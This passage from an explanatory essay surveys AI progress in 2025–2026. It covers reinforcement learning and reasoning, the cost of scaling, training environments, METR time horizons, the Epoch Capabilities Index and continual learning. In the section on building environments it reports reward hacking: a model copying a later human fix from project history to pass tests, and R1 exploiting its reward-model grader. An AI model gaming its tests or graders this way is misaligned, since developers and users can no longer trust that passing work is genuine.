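The low cost of R1-Zero's training raised a suspicion that pretraining had already given the model its ability to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It shows what a model can do at all, so a correct answer counts even if nobody could have picked it out from the wrong ones. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however large *k* is.

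Models trained by trial and error solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, coding and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The starting model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which is consistent with it already being able to write them. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on R1's written solutions, outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts.

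One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that a trained model beat its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the starting model's solutions by hand. It had solved 25 of the hardest problems on an easier test, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. They saw the same crossover in coding, where a guess almost never passes the tests. Guessing may explain part of their result in mathematics, but not all of it.

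Others thought the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer and reported strategies that the starting model didn't find even with extensive sampling. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, those gains faded after thousands of steps, and performance sometimes fell. BroRL, the follow-up method, increases the number of attempts per question.

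Experiments with small models give a better answer, because researchers can control the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, taught a model simple rules for replacing strings of letters, then gave it puzzles that took too many steps to fit within the length limit. The model could solve the harder ones only by combining several rules into one step. In 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved none of the puzzles at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such puzzles within 16 attempts. It first got better at the single rules, then began to combine them in valid ways and reuse those combinations on later puzzles. The result also held for a model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logic circuits.

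Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on successful solutions alone. Models trained only on successes improved faster at first but then levelled off, because they learned to copy whole solutions, including invalid steps that happened to lead to the right answer. Reinforcement learning also uses failed solutions, so a bad step that is more common in those becomes less probable, even if it appears in some successful ones.

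*OMEGA* (2025) found the opposite on mathematics problems. Training improved the skills it covered, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could solve two kinds of algebra problem didn't learn to chain them together unless it had seen some chained examples before reinforcement learning began. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, a model learned to solve a family of puzzles completely when it was trained in stages.

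Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length, which the models could already solve, didn't raise pass@128 on them. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the models had almost always failed. Training on problems that were much too hard helped little. The models also needed some exposure during pretraining to transfer their skills to a new kind of story problem. They succeeded if simple examples of it had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

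The advantage formula explains why a seed matters, since a group of solutions that all fail has no effect on training. An example may also explain why the two sides could disagree for so long. If a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in 24. The model could already do each step some of the time before training, so one can say that training only strengthened an existing ability, but in practice nobody could have obtained the whole solution by sampling.

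### Who pays for the gains?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025), he compares Anthropic's first reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only a little better. Most of its lead came from its ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Whoever runs the model pays for those extra tokens with every question.

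Ord then used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare the two kinds of scaling. A hundred times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information each attempt supplies. In pretraining the model learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right. Ord discusses this further in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

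Developers could afford such increases only because reinforcement learning had used so little compute to begin with. Raising it from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% increases total training compute by about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point, and in November Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before scaling stopped being cheap. After that, he argued, developers would have to rely on scaling inference, which gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

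Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers bring much of the gain, and that more inference is often more cost-effective than more training when a model can already do a task, but it disputes how long the high cost of inference lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which cost about a third as much despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it could cost $500 two years later.

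Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 uncertain, because it comes from the slopes of a few points on charts that OpenAI published without full numbers. Better training recipes can also change the slope. On comparable tests, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of the method DeepSeek had used, though at a much smaller scale. The comparison doesn't apply to some tasks, because the earlier model couldn't have done them with any amount of inference.

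Ord's point about the frontier holds despite falling costs. Last year's abilities get cheaper, but anyone who wants the newest ones still has to pay for long answers. The fall in costs may also be partly an illusion if cheap models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Ord's forecast was weaker in assuming that the scaling of pretraining had stalled. According to Kourabi and Patel, other developers had gained a lot from it, and OpenAI had since fixed its own problems. Some developers also had more room than xAI to expand reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute on post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pretraining, so it could have increased post-training tenfold while raising total compute by less than half.

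### Building places to practise

Pretraining could use text that already existed, but somebody has to make most of the problems for reinforcement learning. For problems beyond plain mathematics, the model also needs an environment, which is a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with the files or software that respond to them. A task is an instruction plus a grader that scores the result. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, the instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table.

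Developers can turn the history of public software into coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started from 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public projects. It rebuilt each project as it stood before the change and ran the tests. A change became a task only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the proposed changes. SWE-smith gets more tasks by putting bugs into working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public projects to train its V3.2 model.

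Training environments for office work take more labour to build. Companies copy popular websites for about $20,000 each, and hire accountants, doctors or lawyers to write the tasks and describe a good result. Barber and Denain got information from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). Most of these people put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One supplier estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on training with each task, so a cheap but faulty task wastes more money than it saves. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

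A task also has to be the right difficulty. The people interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 solutions has only a 28% chance of containing a correct one, and groups without one have no effect on training. With 128 solutions, the chance is 92%. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with a harder one, so they need a constant supply of new tasks.

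Their biggest worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may find a programmer's fix in the project's later history and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so training makes the model more likely to use the same trick again. Barber and Denain were told that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision, even though models had come to cheat less over the previous year.

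The problem is worse where no program can check the result. Programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain, and an essay or a legal strategy has no tests. Developers can have another model grade such work against an expert's list of criteria, but then training also rewards work that the grader wrongly scores highly. When training R1, DeepSeek used ratings from a reward model in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer led R1 to exploit them.

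Slow checks limit reinforcement learning even on some tasks that a program can grade. Guo and colleagues did little of it on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better at those tasks than DeepSeek's earlier model. A business plan takes months or years to succeed or fail, and by then the model has been replaced. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek went back to examples prepared by people and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

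## 2025 and 2026: measuring progress by the length of tasks and by pooled test scores

According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to reach the top of a new benchmark within one to three years, after which their scores no longer show which model is better. Every 2020 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for a 2026 model, so no single test covers the whole period. To compare models across it, METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, while Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's chart became more famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and business people repeatedly post it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce.

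### Timing people to measure machines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures tasks by how long they take a person. It uses 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

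The method has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt.
2. Each AI model attempts every task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time.

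The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. For 21 tasks the researchers had no usable timing and estimated one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

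### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve. At 80%, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal 1/4, and *t*/*h* is 25/137, which gives β ≈ 0.81. The rest follows from the formula:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
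|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.76, so raising the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 takes almost two and a half halvings.

Part of the reason is that a longer task gives a model more chances to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent with the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would halve with each fixed increase in task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The fitted figure is only 25 minutes, probably because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another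 third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore describes a collection of tasks, and a user with one particular two-hour job may face odds of success near 0% or 100%.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the answer completely.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between those releases (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

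The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the growth rate will hardly change.

Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, an early GPT-4 repeated an action that hadn't worked, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. In half of its failures, o1 gave up too soon, though the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

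o3 lay above the long-run trend, so growth might already have sped up. In January 2026, METR revised its suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend had become much steeper. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

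| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

These figures come from different versions of the suite, and the later figures are rough. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, but the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

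METR was running out of tasks for measuring a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. Measuring it requires tasks that the model fails, and METR says most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, estimates that a doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving only about 6% more of the suite. That is roughly 14 of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, if all tasks count equally.

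With so little data on the longest tasks, small choices in the analysis can noticeably change the estimates. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Lewis also reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it had failed oddly makes its horizon about 25% shorter. This happens because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Perfect scores on the short ones make the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

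By May, METR's estimate for the early Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, again with a wide interval. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a larger suite, with tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week requires three doublings and took about ten months, which roughly matches that rate. The slowdown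 predicted in *METR Time Horizons* had not arrived.

The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, though. Timing a month-long task means paying a professional for a month, or paying several if the researchers want an average. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which infers a task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. The conversion is an extrapolation for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

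METR also added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff rated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

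A handful of such tasks can't establish a trend, and adding more is slow because experts have to judge every result. METR's Matt Putz said that tasks that rely heavily on judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". AI progress is therefore measured best on the tasks that developers can most easily train for.

### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The ECI covers a wider range of tests and doesn't need human times. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The basic formula is

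expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Nobody sets the difficulties in advance. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they reproduce the known scores as well as possible. Models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks:

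- An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
- A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model. It scores 27% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark lies 1 unit above the middle model.
- A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, 1 unit above its difficulty.

The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, though they have no test in common. Epoch AI does this with 41 benchmarks. The size of a unit and the position of zero are arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

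The first version of the index used the single best-fitting set of values. Epoch AI's current method adds Bayesian modelling, which weights many possible sets of values by how well they fit the data and the starting assumptions, so each model gets a range as well as a score. For example, o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a 90% interval of 142.6 to 147.3. Because the intervals overlap, the 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that o3 is more capable. The ranges also assume that the index's formula is right.

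### Did progress speed up?

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A change in slope can appear by chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the apparent acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

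Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because a flexible curve can match past data well and still be useless for forecasting, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only the early data and checked its predictions against the next six months of data. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

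Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a break in the trend. Across those three, a single straight line was the worst predictor, and the best was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained much for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

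All three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. It also can't say whether more reinforcement learning, more inference compute or written-out reasoning caused the acceleration, since all three arrived within a few months of one another.

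The test also could not determine whether progress would keep accelerating. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. A one-time change of pace and a continuing acceleration look similar over 18 months but lead to very different forecasts. Later in the year, METR estimated a further 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

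### Tidy tasks and noisy clocks

Most of METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which ordinary work seldom has. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. These findings are decent evidence that the measured rate of progress applies beyond METR's original tasks, but weaker evidence that the measured level of ability does, since METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

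METR also bases its times on people who are new to the task, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success was in line with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take an experienced insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

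In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates time horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google published on work their own employees give to AI. At 80% success, the horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on the ECI and METR's data are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, a gap Naam considers far too large to explain away.

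If the companies measured task length by how long experienced employees take, the contractor effect alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for messiness and everything else. Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. I don't think these explanations justify using METR's horizon to forecast what an agent can do in an office, but they make the two sets of numbers less contradictory than they look.

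The human timings are another weak point. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it rests on one or two attempts, and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, because successful attempts alone underestimate how long tasks take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time as well.

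### Is there a scale of capability at all?

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of improvement, as equal steps on a thermometer mean equal changes in temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a bigger leap than another. This objection would stand even if the tasks were realistic and the timings perfect.

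Time horizons can exaggerate how much models have improved. The newsletter Understanding AI says that one could call GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 719 minutes, was a greater advance over Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI at all. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and hardly anyone believes it was that large an advance.

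Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because of how quickly the time people need rises with a task's difficulty. An adult recalls a multiplication table in a second but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps in task length on a logarithmic scale still differ in difficulty for models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

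The ECI's units come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. A clipped straight line fits the benchmark scores practically as well. A different curve would change the distances between models but leave their order much the same.

This also casts doubt on the acceleration of 2024. METR's suite combines single-step tasks that take under a minute with longer tasks that have many steps. Small gains on each step compound over a long task, just as small gains on each token compound when an answer counts only if every token is right. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, and Lewis finds that the bend in METR's data comes at about that point. The benchmarks added to the ECI since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, which could also make steady improvement look faster. WeirdML, a single benchmark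 that isn't pieced together in this way, shows no bend. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive because it is also consistent with a real acceleration.

A defender of the time horizon can answer that hours are worth measuring in themselves because employers pay for them. One can claim that models now complete week-long software tasks, and that this length doubles about every four months, without relying on any scale of intelligence. Lewis grants that human time has a true zero and meaningful ratios, but doubts that it tracks usefulness closely. While the horizon grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them down by about 20% to finding that it sped them up by perhaps 20%, with many caveats.

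Despite all of these objections, the ranking of models holds, at least when the gaps are large, and the length of checkable software tasks that models can complete has still grown rapidly. The claim that AI in general began improving two or three times faster is not well supported, because it requires both a scale with equal steps and evidence from outside programming and mathematics.

Lewis advises asking narrower questions and answering each in its own units. Epoch AI asked one such question in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

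## 2025 and 2026: attempts to make models keep learning after training

An employee with a year's experience in a job is much more useful than an equally able newcomer. METR's contractors, for example, took far longer than its own staff to make the same repairs. Language models mostly don't build up this kind of experience, because they retain what they learn during use only as text.

Suppose an insurer has an AI system that assesses claims for storm damage. Last month it approved several claims for roof tiles that had broken years earlier, so a supervisor wrote notes on how to recognize old damage, such as by moss on a broken edge. This month the system reads the notes before each claim and recognizes the moss as a sign of old damage. A human assessor who had reviewed the same claims would do so too, and would probably also have become better at spotting old damage without moss. The notes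 contain only what the supervisor noticed and could put into words, so the system is about as good as it was before on claims they don't cover.

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning: gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience without losing old skills. Dwarkesh Patel drew wide attention to it in June 2025, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce the show, and rated them 5 out of 10 at jobs such as finding good clips in a transcript. Human editors improved by noticing what worked, but the tools never did. Patel compares giving a model written feedback to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of instructions. A model could pick up his taste halfway through a session, after seeing a few paragraphs rewritten,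 but lost it by the next session.

### Why not simply keep training?

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its daily work, but training a network on something new can erase what it learned before. Researchers showed this in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism. It computes

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

When both parameters start at zero and the network is trained to output 2 for the input (1, 1), it settles at *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1. Training it next to output 3 for the input (1, 0) raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because only *w*₁ affects that output. The output for (1, 1) then becomes 4. The values *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would have given the correct output for both inputs, and training that alternates between the two finds them. Training on (1, 0) alone doesn't, because its loss doesn't measure the error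 on (1, 1).

Developers therefore mix old data in with the new, which works but makes every update take more compute. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting is a smaller obstacle than researchers once thought. Modern models go through pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in turn, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Skills that seem lost also tend to survive in the earlier layers, and retraining the last layers can bring them back. Wider networks have more room, so updates for different tasks interfere less often. However, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites some evidence that larger language models forget more.

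The other danger is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. As training went on, many of its units stopped responding to any input, and the rest became more alike.

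Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is based on the observation that a new network learns well partly because its random starting values are small and varied. Networks lose that variety during ordinary training. The algorithm keeps restoring it by scoring how much each unit contributes to the output and resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to new random values. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks.

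Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed, a former student. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so a model that stops updating is bound to go wrong somewhere. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulator is also much simpler than the world. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The picture experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered the old ones. Resetting little-used units might erase a skill the network needs only once a year.

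### Keeping experience as text

Most deployed systems avoid both dangers by leaving the parameters unchanged and putting past experience into the model's input. The simplest way is to include the whole record, and several companies offer models that accept one to two million tokens. When the record is longer than that, the model can write a summary or a file of notes, or the system can use retrieval, which means storing the record in a database and fetching the passages that best match the current task.

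Many people think this will be enough. *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, which surveys AI safety researchers and collects other people's forecasts, quotes several of them. Zvi Mowshowitz expected in February 2026 that skill files and context would be "plenty good enough", and that this would be clear within the year. Any lesson trained into a model's parameters would also have to be trained into its successor a few months later, whereas a text file carries over. The AI policy writer Dean Ball described how Claude Opus 4.6, before starting a project, looked through earlier projects on the same computer. It found that a data set had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier and planned for it. An engineer might need weeks on the job to learn this.

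Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case that continual learning is easier than it looks. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he said that nothing in principle prevents models from taking inputs of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He also said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but needed only reinforcement learning and room to write. Even without continual learning, he argued, ten million Nobel-level biologists who couldn't absorb a new textbook would still make a lot of discoveries.

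Patel pressed Amodei on this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. Amodei said that programmers seldom complain that a coding agent hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it reads in minutes code that a new employee would take six months to understand. Patel answered that programming is unusual because nearly everything is written down. For a job like video editing, Amodei expects a model to study the old episodes, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and to ask the staff about the rest. So they disagree mainly about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is, or could be, written down.

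Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much models actually gain from their own experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with odd conventions, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It earns more for using fewer exploratory queries, so it pays to remember the conventions. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its history:

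normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input did best, gaining 25.4% of the possible improvement over a fresh start. That is about the same as rising from 40 out of 100 to 55, a gain of 15 of the 60 points available. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a purpose-built memory system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often kept an early wrong conclusion even after feedback had contradicted it.

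These results partly support both sides. Plain text in the input did better than cleverer designs, as Mowshowitz and others would expect. But the full record also did better than notes on it, which fits Patel's complaint that a summary loses the part that matters. Patel had seen a coding agent undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

Notes can also make a model perform worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes a study in which a model kept rewriting and condensing its notes. The notes helped at first, but as the rewriting went on, the model came to do worse than it did with no notes. Notes also don't always carry over to a new model as easily as Mowshowitz's argument assumes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites work in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did without them, because they contained the first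 model's habits as well as facts about the task.

### Memory inside the network

A transformer's attention adapts to every new token but retains nothing once the text leaves the context, and its parameters, which store what it learned in training, stay fixed afterward. Several designs add an intermediate memory in the form of layers that keep training while the model processes text, an approach called test-time training.

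Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how it works. For each piece of text, the model produces a key and a value, much as in attention, and the memory network tries to produce the value from the key. Its error measures how surprising the text is. The memory network then changes its own weights:

step = η × previous step − θ × gradient of the error

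new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + step

Here θ is the speed of learning, η is how much of the last surprise carries over, and α is how fast old content fades. During ordinary training, the model learns to set all three based on the text it is processing, and so learns what to remember. To recall something, it passes a new key through the memory network.

Titans scored above 90% on questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens, after it was trained for that task. Its memory stays the same size however long the text is. But the largest version Google described had 760 million parameters.

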